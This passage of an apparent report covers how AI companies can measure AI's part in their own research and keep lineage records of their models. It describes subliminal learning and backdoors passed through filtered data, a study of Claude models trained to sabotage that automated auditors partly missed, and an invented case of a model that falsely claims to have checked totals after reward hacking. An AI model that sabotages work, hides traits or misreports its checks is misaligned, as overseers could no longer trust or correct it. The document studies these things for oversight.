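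How often people intervene bears more directly on who is in control. OpenAI had a model examine research tasks that staff had given to agents, estimate how long each would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. It excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but someone had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

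This figure leaves out the tasks that failed, and it counts answering a small question the same as rescuing the project. A later fall in interventions could mean that agents needed less help or that people had stopped watching. The figure still helps to qualify the running times, because it shows that many of those agent-hours included human steering. OpenAI announced in the same publication that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet this definition and still need frequent interventions, although the word "intern" might suggest fewer.

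Some changes at OpenAI did not appear in the agents' logs. Several teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that received those requests instead. Agents had apparently taken over work that colleagues did for one another as a favour, which a list of official tasks could easily omit.

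### Hard cases

Suppose a researcher types one sentence and an agent works on it for a week without stopping. The agent has run for 168 hours, or 21 agent-workdays, and the researcher has worked for perhaps a minute, so by running time AI did practically everything. The automation level is AL4 if the researcher then examines the result and can reject it, and AL5 if the result goes straight into the next model. The researcher may also have supplied the research idea, as in "Test whether removing duplicate documents improves the model's arithmetic", or left the agent to find one, as in "make the model better at arithmetic". The company should therefore log the choice of question and the execution as separate tasks, and keep the researcher's original sentence.

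If a person edits one line in ten thousand, AI has written 99.99% of the code, whether the edit corrects a spelling mistake in a comment or changes the rule that decides which answers earn a reward in training, and so affects everything the model learns. It matters even more whether the person reviewed the other 9,999 lines. Someone who read them all and found one fault was supervising the work. If the person opened the file only to fix the spelling, AI in effect wrote the rest autonomously, even though a human name appears in the file's history. The log of edits would look the same in both cases, so the company also needs to know which parts somebody reviewed.

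The last case is an agent that chooses from a list of ideas a person came up with. If there are twenty ideas and the company has enough computing power to test only one, the agent decides what the company will learn. The choice may take a few seconds and a single line of text, so neither running time nor spending would reflect it. This also weakens one of OpenAI's more reassuring results. When the company sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories, high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction, but it measured output in tokens, the fragments of words that models produce, and a decision can take very few of them.

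Other evidence suggests that people still make most such choices. In the 400,000 coding sessions that Anthropic studied, which ran from October 2025 to April 2026, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. But that balance may be shifting. In an Anthropic experiment that The Next Web describes, Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. As agents get better at such choices, staff will have more reason to let agents make them.

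### What to log from the start

A company that could keep only one of these measures should keep the automation level of each task, using a fixed list of tasks. It is the only one of the five that tracks who makes the decisions, and it also covers work that involves no code. But the scale is subjective and companies will probably revise it, so the company should also log each task's original instruction, the options considered, any interventions and the reasons for them, which parts of the result somebody reviewed, and who approved it. It can then regrade old work under a new definition. Agents' logs already contain much of this information, but not what a person read or why that person intervened.

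Staff do not need to do this for every task. If a company examined 400 randomly chosen tasks and the true share at AL4 was 26%, its estimate would be within about four percentage points of the true share 95% of the time. This margin covers only random sampling error, and a larger sample would not correct for a biased rater or records that omit conversations.

Running time, spending and code share take almost no effort to add, because computers already record them, and they help explain changes in the level. If the share of tasks rated as AI-led jumps while agents' running time and the number of interventions stay flat, the raters may have become more generous. If running time triples and the levels do not change, staff are probably giving agents more work of the same kind. If people intervene less often but agents succeed no more often, a manager should find out whether anyone is still checking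 the work.

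## How much faster models improve because of AI

A company whose AI agents lead a quarter of its work may still be improving its models no faster than before. Two test results are enough to show that a new model is better than the last one. To show that its models are improving faster than before, the company needs several years of results on the same scale. To show that AI is the cause, it also has to estimate how fast the models would have improved without AI, which no test measures directly.

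Progress has sped up before for other reasons. The best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. At the time, companies did not yet have agents to do much of their coding. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning.

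### Bottlenecks in people's work and in computing

Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, describes how much a job speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If a share p of the job goes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 of them go ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to eight and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days and goes 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could go at most five times faster. If the 26% of work that Claude led at Anthropic in August took no time and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times faster.

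The law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, and they may not. Kwa (2026) examined the eightfold rise in code output per engineer at Anthropic. If coding had taken half of the engineers' time, and every project needed a fixed ratio of code to other work, code output could at most have doubled before the other work limited it. Because it rose eightfold, either staff found good uses for the extra code or much of it was worth little. Kwa used a formula in which more of one kind of work can partly make up for a shortage of another. With half of the time spent on coding, total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is lower, around 2.5, because agents write longer programs and people ask them for things they would never have built by hand. Others at METR disagree with the analysis, and Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly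 an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

Researchers who work faster still have to wait for their experiments to run. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that progress in algorithms is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is how fast staff work and C is the computing available for experiments. If staff work four times faster with the same computing, algorithms improve about 2.1 times faster. Algorithms account for perhaps two-thirds of progress and larger training runs for the rest, so models improve about 1.75 times faster overall. To double the overall pace, staff would have to work more than five times faster.

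The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research also finds 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, and with those values the same fourfold gain would make models improve 1.3 to 2.1 times faster. A company therefore cannot work out its rate of progress from its staff's productivity alone, and has to measure the models as well.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure this at Anthropic in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models'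 abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Single benchmarks are a poor guide to progress over several years, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks by giving each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. The model's predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), which is 50% when C equals D. The index uses the values that best fit all the known scores together. It can therefore compare two models that took different tests, as long as results from other models link those tests. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version) scores 130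 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

The index becomes less precise as models approach full marks. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model at 140 scores 50% and one at 150 scores 73%. A model at 170 scores 95%, and another ten points of ability add only three percentage points, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. METR notes that models are increasingly close to full marks on Anthropic's benchmarks. The index also has no natural unit, so gaining points on it twice as fast need not mean that models become useful twice as fast.

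METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make about two years of its earlier progress in one year. The interval accounts only for noise in the scores under one method of analysis. When METR varied the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1, almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, 1.9 probably overstates the change.

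The choice of Anthropic models also affects the estimate. Much of the recent rise came with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used internally and described in April 2026 without releasing it to the public. The writer Benjamin Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model's high scores might be a fluke, and that one uncertain data point should barely move a trend. METR also had scores for later internal models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that these scores raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the data hard to explain by a single jump.

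A jump followed by a smaller acceleration remains possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted the data quite well. The difference matters more for forecasts than for the record of the past year, because a jump may happen only once, for example from an unusually large model, while a steeper slope suggests that the faster pace will last.

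### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's role.

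A percentage of this kind also depends on how one divides the credit. Suppose progress doubles because extra staff multiply the pace by 1.2, extra computing by 1.25 and AI by 1.33. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.5 times the old one, so AI accounts for half of the increase. But if AI had been the only change, the pace would have risen by just a third. Both answers are correct, because each factor adds more to the pace when the others are present. In METR's case the choice makes little difference. AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, whether one takes 80% of the increase or divides the multipliers in proportion. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives the same figure from METR's report.

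Lifland and colleagues stress that this effect is much larger than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates what doubling the overall pace would require. Algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so staff would have to work four to nine times as fast. Because each discovery makes the next one harder, keeping up the pace for several months might take a tenfold gain. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calls these numbers very uncertain.

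Progress may also have become easier for reasons unrelated to AI's help. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives the example of reinforcement learning, where the same research effort began to produce larger improvements. Davidson still thinks METR's result rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing must cancel out gains in labour, though such a shortage could slow progress later. AI was not yet making major contributions to training on its own, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon could. If METR is right, AI can roughly double the pace of progress while people still lead most of the research. Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at a doubling due to AI, and METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the company's July models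 had already crossed it.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind the 80% because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld confidential details that might speed up its competitors. That concern is reasonable, since knowing what slows down a leading company would help its rivals. But the same details would let an outsider judge whether AI or a better training method had produced the gains.

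Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, but METR also states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain. The public has good grounds to believe that Anthropic's scores have risen faster, but has little more than a careful evaluator's judgement on how much of that is due to AI.

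### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, the kind of bottleneck Amdahl's law describes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

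Six weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different explanation. In an interview described in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Google had released four of them between 13 October and 18 November, starting with Argon. He used the term loosely to mean AI that helps researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate data and find faults, and he did not suggest that the process runs without people.

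The two accounts are partly compatible. A company can release four versions in five weeks without its models improving any faster over the year, and the later models may have gained more from AI than Argon did. But the accounts give different reasons for the strength of the same series of models. The October report is better evidence about the overall pace because it refers to an index the company tracks over time. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding, since Google DeepMind and Anthropic use different indexes, and nobody has published a comparison of their models' progress on the same internal tests.

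### What staff believe about their own speed

Asking staff how much AI helps them is easy, but people judge their own speed badly. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one, and the developers recorded how long each took. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

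The slowdown no longer applies, because the tools of early 2025 are long out of date. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, although both confidence intervals included no effect. METR (2026) regards these results as unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some developers would not take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the developers withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed some of the cases in which AI helped most.

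Another problem with surveys of AI companies' own staff is that "productivity" can mean several things. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview cited a fourfold gain from a staff survey. Redwood Research objected that the company had not explained what the figure meant or how it had conducted the survey. Staff might have been estimating how much longer the same week's work would take without AI, or how much faster everyone would have to think, type and talk to get equally valuable work done without it.

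The time AI saves can greatly overstate how much more valuable research it produces. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on work that AI does not affect, and ten hours directing agents that produce charts and software. If making those products by hand would take 90 hours, the week's work would take 120 hours without AI, a threefold gain. But the researcher would never have made most of them by hand. If they are worth no more than 20 hours of ordinary research, the week was worth at most 50 hours, and the real gain is at most 1.25-fold.

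Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that AI help then had about the same effect as having staff work 1.55 times as fast. It considered a true fourfold gain very unlikely, and alarming if real. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the overall pace would take a gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, or roughly fortyfold, while Redwood Research put the requirement at about fivefold. By November, Cotra reports, Anthropic staff were informally estimating a twelvefold gain. Under Redwood Research's formula, that would make overall progress almost three times as fast, well above METR's central estimate. The speedup would be smaller if discoveries have become harder to make in the meantime or if staff still overestimate their speed.

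A survey is more useful if the company publishes the exact question, how long people spent answering, and whether its leaders believe the result. Redwood Research would rather survey employees who understand the different meanings of a productivity gain than a representative sample, ideally through a third party. The company should also keep the individual answers. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as negative.

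### What to record so that the causes can be separated

To measure how fast its models improve, a company needs a fixed set of tests. It has to keep the questions, the scoring code and the computing allowed for each answer unchanged, and keep the questions out of training data. Any fixed set eventually becomes too easy. Before that happens, the company should add harder tests and run several generations of stored models on both sets to connect the old scale to the new one.

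An AI company should also record its headcount and computing use every month, with separate computing entries for training runs, experiments and research agents. METR could discount training compute as a cause of Anthropic's acceleration only because Anthropic had figures for METR to examine. Headcount records should show what kind of work people do, because hiring salespeople does not speed up research.

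Trials that compare work with and without AI measure its effect most directly. METR suggests shorter and more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. A company can assign tasks instead of relying on volunteers, which makes it harder for people to withhold the tasks that suit AI best, but it will be reluctant to take agents away from its best researchers. A less disruptive trial would give some staff the newest model and others last year's. This would show what a year of better agents has added, but not what agents contribute in total. Neither kind of trial shows whether faster work leads to better models, since experiments may still have to wait for computing power.

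Finally, the company should log every known change in method, with its date, and occasionally train a small model with the old recipe and the same amount of computing as one trained with the new recipe. If the old recipe's model scores five points lower on the index, the new methods are worth about five points at that scale. The log should also record who or what proposed each change and did the work behind it. Otherwise, a better form of reinforcement learning could be counted as separate from AI's help even though an agent found it.

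## The record of how each model was made

A dated log of changes in method helps a company explain why its models began to improve faster. When a model turns out to have a fault, the company also needs to know which of those changes could have caused it, what data each change used, and which later models may have inherited the fault. A lineage record holds this information. It lists the earlier models, data, code, experiments and decisions that went into a model, and who or what produced each.

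Companies already keep documents that overlap with this record. A model card describes a finished model at one moment: what it is for, how well it does on tests and where it fails. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2018 so that users could see how a model performed for different groups of people, not only on average. Frontier companies now publish much longer versions, usually called system cards, which also cover the safeguards around the model. A datasheet explains why and how somebody collected a dataset and what uses it suits. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, also in 2018, borrowing the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet of its characteristics. At that time people wrote the training code and chose the data, so the designers of these formats had little reason to ask which AI system had done the work.

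A change log lists what changed and when, but often not why. An activity log lists everything that people, agents and computers did, in chronological order, without marking which entries are important. Suppose an agent installs a new filter for training data. The datasheet describes the remaining data, the change log has a line reading "new filter, 12 May", and the activity log has 40,000 lines of the agent's output from that day. The lineage record shows that the agent tried three filters, that a named researcher chose the strictest one and why, and which models trained on the filtered data.

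### What system cards report about AI's part

Current system cards contain very little of this record. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said it was the company's first model for which other models had a significant role in supervising training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not mention this. Its few short paragraphs explain that OpenAI used diverse datasets, filtered them, and applied reinforcement learning so that the model would reason before answering. A reader cannot learn which models supervised the training, what they could change, or who checked their work. The card has a dated change log, but it lists corrections to the card, such as new scores on a medical test that OpenAI had set up wrongly.

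The cards give much more space to what a new model could do for later research. OpenAI tested Astra on 41 real bugs from its own experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, and Astra scored 78%. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a statement by METR (2026), which considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. These tests help predict how the new model may affect its successors, but they contain no information about how earlier models affected it.

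*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, an Anthropic study (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), confirms that existing Claude models help to build and test new ones. But the public gets few details about particular models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on deeplearning.ai, lists the training data and methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. The companies may well keep better records internally, and a short public card is weak evidence that they do not.

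### Subliminal learning

When a researcher changes a training recipe, colleagues can still ask them why a year later. When an agent makes the change, its reasons may exist only in its transcript (the record of its reasoning, commands and results), and they are lost if the company deletes it. The agent may also have faults, which it can pass on through work that looks good.

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and think about them all the time. They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and a program discards any answer containing anything except numbers and separators. Another model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction about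 cats. When the researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, it answers "cat" far more often than before. Cloud's group obtained the same effect with computer code and written reasoning instead of numbers.

In the original experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and the student having the same base model, meaning the same pretrained weights. A plausible explanation is that the teacher's preference slightly alters which numbers it generates. A student that starts from the same weights can most easily imitate those numbers by changing in the same direction as the teacher, so it picks up the preference too. A model with different weights would have to change in a different way to imitate the same numbers. Cloud's group proved a limited version of this. If both models start from identical weights, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs cannot move the student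 away from the teacher, whatever the data are about.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA, a form of training that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and adjusting a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. One student model's answers mentioned wolves 50% of the time, up from 9% before training, but only 13% when the researchers left out the system prompt used in its training.

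Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found subliminal learning when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also found a much weaker effect between models with different bases. Among the runs with a clear effect, the probability the student assigned to the teacher's favourite animal typically rose by 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and by less than one point when they differed in both their starting weights and the order of their pretraining data. Nobody has published a measurement of how often subliminal learning occurs in a frontier company's own training, where the models are thousands of times larger and the data far more varied.

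People are unlikely to find the signal by reading the data. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with random ones that matched them only in how often each number appeared. In Pythia, a family of small open models, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. A reviewer would have to notice that some numbers appeared slightly too often.

Testing the student may not reveal the trait either. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, passed a liking for owls down chains of ten models, each a fresh copy of the same base trained only on numbers from the model before it. The first students mentioned owls in 56% of their answers and the tenth generation in 21%. When the researchers removed the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls. The models' internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction, and adding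 that shift to an untouched copy of the base made it mention owls. The researchers chose two of the three chains because most of the teachers' output survived the filter, so these rates may not be typical. A trait can also change as it passes between models. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student sometimes acquired a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, and a test for only the teacher's trait would have missed the related one.

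*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off, passed between models in the same way as a harmless liking for owls. Researchers have since found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave. A company therefore cannot rely on inspecting a dataset. It has to record which model generated the data, which base model that model came from, and what instructions it had at the time. The instructions matter because the cat-loving teacher was an ordinary model with an unusual prompt, so its name and version alone would not have distinguished the numbers it generated from harmless ones.

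### One change to a training recipe

The following invented record contains what a company would need. The company has fine-tuned Models 6 to 9 from the same pretrained base, B4. In March, while the company is preparing Model 7, an agent proposes and tests a change to the recipe.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | "Raise Model 7's score on spreadsheet problems without lengthening training by more than 5%", 3 March |
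| Requester | Ana Ruiz, training researcher |
| Agent and version | Run 5512 of Model 6 (weights of 14 February), with links to its instructions and transcript |
| Permissions | Read the training code, edit a separate copy, use 2,000 hours of chip time; no access to test answers or to the full training run |
| Data and their source | Dataset D-88: 31,000 spreadsheet calculations by Model 6-T, an experimental version of Model 6 with extra reinforcement learning on spreadsheets (base B4, instructions linked). 6-T wrote 40,000 solutions; a program dropped those with wrong answers and cut all text except the calculations |
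| Experiments | D-88 as 5% of the fine-tuning data: score up 2 points. As 10%: up 4. As 20%: training became unstable and the agent stopped it. Human-written calculations as 10%: up 1 |
| Evaluation | Spreadsheet test, version 3: 61% before, 65% after. Standard safety tests: no change. Not tested: whether the model is honest about checking its work |
| Reviewer | Tom Lind, who read the code change and 50 of the calculations, but not the transcript |
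| Approver | Mei Tan, head of training, 12 March. Reason: "Four times the gain from human-written data, at almost no extra cost" |
| Models affected | Model 7. Added later: Model 8, which trained on data from Model 7, and Model 9, which trained on data from Model 8 |
| How to undo it | Restart Model 7's fine-tuning from the saved copy of B4 without D-88; about three days |

Recording the failed run at 20% stops the next agent from wasting chip time on the same idea. The reviewer's entry is useful mainly because it lists what he did not read, though it doesn't show whether he understood the rest. Software should add the affected models to the record whenever somebody uses a model's output as training data, because few people will go back to update an entry from March.

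### Tracing a fault back two generations

In November, testers find that Model 9 falsely claims to have checked a spreadsheet total in 4% of their test tasks. The company runs the same tasks on the older models it has stored and gets 7% for Model 8, 12% for Model 7 and 0.5% for Model 6. The fault probably began with Model 7.

Model 7's lineage record lists nine changes from Model 6, three of which used data that a model had written. Two of those datasets came from Model 6, which hardly ever makes the false claim. The third, D-88, came from Model 6-T. The company still has 6-T's weights, and on the same tasks 6-T makes the claim 45% of the time. Its own record shows that it learned to do this during the extra reinforcement learning, when the scoring program gave credit to any answer stating that the model had checked the total, whether or not it had. Nobody reading D-88 could have noticed,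 because the agent's program had removed every such statement and left only the calculations.

The investigators know that data from a faulty model reached Model 7, but not yet whether the data caused the fault. They fine-tune Model 7 twice more from the saved copy of B4, once with D-88 and once with human-written calculations. The rate is 12% with D-88 and 0.6% with the human-written calculations, which shows that the data caused the fault. They then search for everything else that 6-T produced and find two more datasets, one of them in a customer-service model that nobody had suspected.

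The entry on how to undo the change now covers only part of the repair. Removing D-88 fixes Model 7, but Models 8 and 9 were trained on the output of earlier models, so the company would have to replace that data and retrain both. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues more generally that flaws that reach a trained model are expensive to repair, because the repair means retraining, and that the company may never detect them.

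The investigation would have failed if the agent had entered the source of D-88 as "Model 6", since Model 6 passes the test. This kind of imprecision is an easy mistake to make. OpenAI warns in its card that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, which does little harm in a table of scores but would mislead someone tracing a fault. The investigation would also have ended early if the company had deleted 6-T after the experiment.

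### Making the record precise and hard to alter

Programmers already use version control, software that stores every saved state of a set of files along with the author, the date and a comment. Git, the most common such system, identifies each state by a hash, a short string that a formula computes from the contents. Changing a single character changes the hash, and with a modern formula nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A record that contains the hash therefore refers to exactly one version of the code. Datasets and weights are too large for Git, but a company can store them elsewhere and enter their hashes. Agents also need their own accounts, or Git will attribute their changes to people who may never have seen them.

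A hash identifies a file but does not show where it came from. Software companies have had this problem for years, because attackers sometimes insert malicious code into a program while it is being built. One solution is a provenance statement, in which the system that builds the program lists the inputs, the steps and the hash of the result. The system signs the statement with a secret cryptographic key, so that anyone can check who issued it and that nobody has altered it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that Google introduced in 2021, grades how trustworthy such statements are. At its higher levels, the build system issues them itself and keeps the key out of the developers' reach. A related system, in-toto, lets a project's owner specify in advance who may carry out each step. A checker can then confirm that the output of each step is the input of the next.

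*AI Identity* (2026) describes how SLSA and the signing service Sigstore now extend to AI, with verifiable records of training pipelines, fine-tuning steps and deployment. In the spreadsheet example, the data pipeline would have signed a statement that D-88 came from 6-T, and the agent could not have substituted another name. But a signature only establishes who made a statement, so if somebody had loaded the wrong weights under the label "6-T", the pipeline would have signed a false statement. Repeating the work is also a weaker check for models than for ordinary software. Programmers can often rebuild a program and get an identical file, but two large training runs with the same recipe rarely produce identical weights, because thousands of chips add numbers in slightly different orders, which changes the rounding errors.

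The record also needs protection, including from people and agents with permission to write to it. In a tamper-evident log, each entry eₙ has a hash hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ), where H is a hash function and hₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash. If an employee changes entry 500 in a log of 9,000 so that the reviewer appears to have read the transcript, the hash of that entry changes, and so does every hash after it.

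The employee could recompute all 8,500 later hashes in well under a second, so the chain is only useful if somebody out of the employee's reach has a copy of a recent hash to check it against. The company might send its auditor the latest hash every hour. In a common format, a hash is only 64 characters long, and it reveals nothing about the contents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring agents' audit trails in a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. *NovaFabric* (2026) presents a "black-box recorder" that seals agents' runs so that investigators can replay and compare them. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests entering the hashes of training datasets in an append-only log before training begins, which would stop a company from later claiming that it had used a cleaner dataset.

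Hash chains reveal changes to a log, but they cannot restore deleted entries or reveal events that were never logged. To recover deleted entries, the company needs full copies of the log in another place, under different administrators, and no agent should have permission to write to both the original and the copies.

Companies also have to decide how long to keep everything. In the example, a rule that deleted transcripts after 90 days would have destroyed the agent's account of its work by June, five months before anyone looked for it. Saving storage is a weak reason for such a rule. A transcript of a million tokens takes up about four megabytes, so 10,000 a day would need about 15 terabytes a year, while the weights of a single model with a trillion parameters need about two terabytes. A sensible minimum, on top of whatever the law requires, is to keep a model's record, data and weights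 for as long as any of its descendants is in use, and for a few years afterwards.

### Model inventories at banks

Banks have kept records of this sort for longer than AI companies. They use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate their losses, and a bad model can cost them a lot of money. In 2011 US supervisors published guidance under which banks keep an inventory of their models, including those still in development or recently retired. Banks document each model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works and what it assumes. People who did not build the model then validate it by examining the reasoning behind it and comparing its predictions with what happened, and their tests and findings go into a validation file. Bodkin and colleagues add that mature banks log important problems that appear once a model is in use, and consistently fix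 them.

AI companies could adopt much of this. Unlike a list of released products, an inventory that includes experimental and retired models would have listed 6-T. A log of problems, each with an owner and a deadline, would show whether anyone had replaced the other two datasets from 6-T after November.

The US guidance, however, no longer offers a direct template. On 17 April 2026 three federal agencies replaced the 2011 text. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The new guidance also sets no enforceable requirements, even for the models it covers. Banks are still expected to manage the excluded systems. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's blog post, quotes the next sentence of the guidance,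 which says a bank's own risk practices should guide its controls for any tool outside the scope. The agencies also plan to ask for information about how banks use AI.

The banks' approach may not transfer easily to AI companies. The guidance defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, and a validator can judge whether the theory suits the purpose. Nobody has a comparable theory that predicts what a frontier model will do after a change to its training data. A bank may also use a credit model for years between major revisions, while an AI company can change a training recipe several times a week. Validators at an AI company would have to concentrate on the few changes that matter most.

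### Volume, secrecy and privacy

A company cannot fill in eleven fields for everything its agents do. It can instead write one entry for each contribution, Bodkin and colleagues' term for a meaningful piece of research work that changes a company's products or beliefs and for which named people are accountable. One contribution may include hundreds of agent runs, and the entry can link to their logs. Software can fill in most of the fields.

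A person reading at 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a transcript of a million tokens, so companies will use AI to search and summarise those logs. Treutlein and colleagues found that warnings can be lost when AI combines the summaries. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor tested all five, producing about 2,100 transcripts with a summary and scores for each. The individual summaries almost always flagged the sabotage, but when the auditor combined them into overall reports, it flagged only one of the three saboteurs. A human researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts identified all five models correctly within two hours. A lineage record should therefore link every summary to the original text, and people should read the most suspicious originals themselves.

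The risk of theft limits who can read the full record. A company can let many of its staff see the outline, such as that Model 7 was trained on data from 6-T, and restrict the data and code to a few. Outsiders see less than staff do. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses how particular training processes might have produced misaligned models and how the company monitors internal use, but the public version is redacted.

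Transcripts also contain personal information, including messages between staff and possibly customers' conversations. A record of who read what could easily become a tool for ranking employees, which would encourage them to open files without reading them. Privacy promises can leave gaps in the record. OpenAI has agreed not to retain some customers' data, so it cannot always explain in detail why its monitoring system stopped an agent. A tamper-evident log creates another problem if somebody has a right to have their data erased, because removing an entry breaks the chain of hashes. The usual solution is to encrypt personal details, put only the encrypted version in the log, and destroy the key when the company has to erase them, so that the hashes still match but nobody can read the details.

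### When an agent's account is wrong

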